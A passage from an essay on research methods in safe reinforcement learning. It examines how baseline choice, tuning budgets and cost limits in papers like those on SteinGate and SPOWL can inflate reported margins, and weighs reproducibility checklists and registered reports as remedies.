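SteinGate may still be the best of the five. CPO, Sauté and Simmer broke the limit much more often, and the episodes in which a careless policy stays within the limit probably have easy layouts, which inflates its return. The convincing comparison is with EVO, which models extreme costs directly. The two methods are equally safe on both tasks, and SteinGate collects about three to four times as much reward. This is the kind of match required under the rule on equal accuracy, and it supports a narrower claim than the one in the text.

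Mistakes of this kind don't always favour the new method. Latyshev and colleagues write that the competing methods without a learned model successfully learn with the four-legged Doggo robot, but in their table all of these methods have a return of 0 with this robot.

SPOWL satisfies the rule on equal cost, because its average cost was at most 5.4 on all seven tasks, and no rival that stayed within the usual limit of 25 collected as much reward. But Latyshev and colleagues stopped every method after 5 million training steps, a twentieth of what Ray and colleagues had used for Doggo, so the zeros for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian may only reflect slow learning.

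SafeDreamer, the baseline most similar to SPOWL, had a return of 0.2 with the Ant robot. Latyshev and colleagues explain that SafeDreamer needs episodes of more than 16 steps and that episodes in this task can end sooner, so it could not start collecting data. The 0.2 in the table therefore reflects a software incompatibility and doesn't measure how well SafeDreamer would control an Ant.

All six abstracts report only favourable results for the proposed method. This is to be expected even when researchers are honest, because they usually abandon methods that don't work. So readers can't tell from the published papers how many similar ideas failed on the same tasks.

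### Code, checklists and registered reports

In 2019 the NeurIPS conference introduced a reproducibility programme to address some of these problems, which Joelle Pineau and colleagues later described. The conference asked researchers to share their code and fill in a checklist about their experiments, and it invited volunteers to try to reproduce the results of accepted papers. Sharing code has since become common, which has helped safe reinforcement learning research. Without public code, for example, Chemingui and colleagues would have had to write their own versions of CPO and EVO.

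These measures mainly help other people obtain the same numbers again, which they can do even when the comparison is weak. If someone reruns a tuned method and an untuned rival from the published code, the tuned method will win again by about the same margin. McGreivy and Hakim place their findings under "interpretation reproducibility", which concerns whether the conclusions follow from the results. They fault most of the articles they criticise for comparing the wrong things, and a checklist covering the number of runs and the hyperparameters will not reveal that.

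Rerunning an old method on new tasks, as Ray and colleagues did with CPO, reveals more than repeating the original experiments. Repeating the 2017 experiments might have confirmed the original result.

McGreivy and Hakim recommend that every paper explain in a separate passage how the researchers chose the baselines and why the comparison is fair. Reviewers should be willing to reject a paper for a bad comparison, but not because its method lost. They also propose registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan of an experiment before anyone runs it and the journal or conference promises to publish the outcome. For safe reinforcement learning, the plan would fix the cost limit, the robots, the number of seeds and the tuning budget for each method, so a team could no longer choose the limit at which its method wins. Registered reports would suit a large comparison of existing methods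 better than the invention of a new one, because inventing a method usually takes many experiments before there is anything to register.

### Cheap tests and inflated margins

Researchers who propose new methods can reasonably argue that new ideas need quick, cheap tests because most ideas fail. If every team had to test on a robot and compare with a carefully tuned MPC before publishing, fewer ideas would appear and only rich laboratories could take part. Zhang and colleagues, for example, openly leave physical tests to future work.

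The defence is good for simulation but much weaker for baselines. A legged robot is expensive, but explaining how the rival methods were tuned takes only a sentence, and running a rival at a second cost limit takes only computing time. In the study of fluid equations, two people carried out the ten reruns. The defence is also hard to combine with strong claims. If a method later fails on a robot, the failure counts much more against a paper that claimed to have made robots safe than against one that called its experiments a first test in simulation.

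An exaggerated margin need not change the order of the methods, but the order did change in seven of the ten reruns by McGreivy and Hakim. In the other three, the order held and the margin was smaller. These included the most cited article, whose solver was 7 times faster instead of 1,000 times.

Exaggerations in safe reinforcement learning are smaller, but so are the margins between methods, so the rankings may be no more reliable. A solver that appears to be 1,000 times faster than its baseline is still faster unless the baseline was 1,000 times too slow. On the Point robot's circling task, SteinGate had a return of 46.15 and EVO 44.27, and both stayed within the limit in 99% of episodes. If tuning raised EVO's return by just over 4%, the order would reverse. On the Point Goal task, EVO would have to improve by a factor of 2.7 without becoming less safe, which is much less likely.
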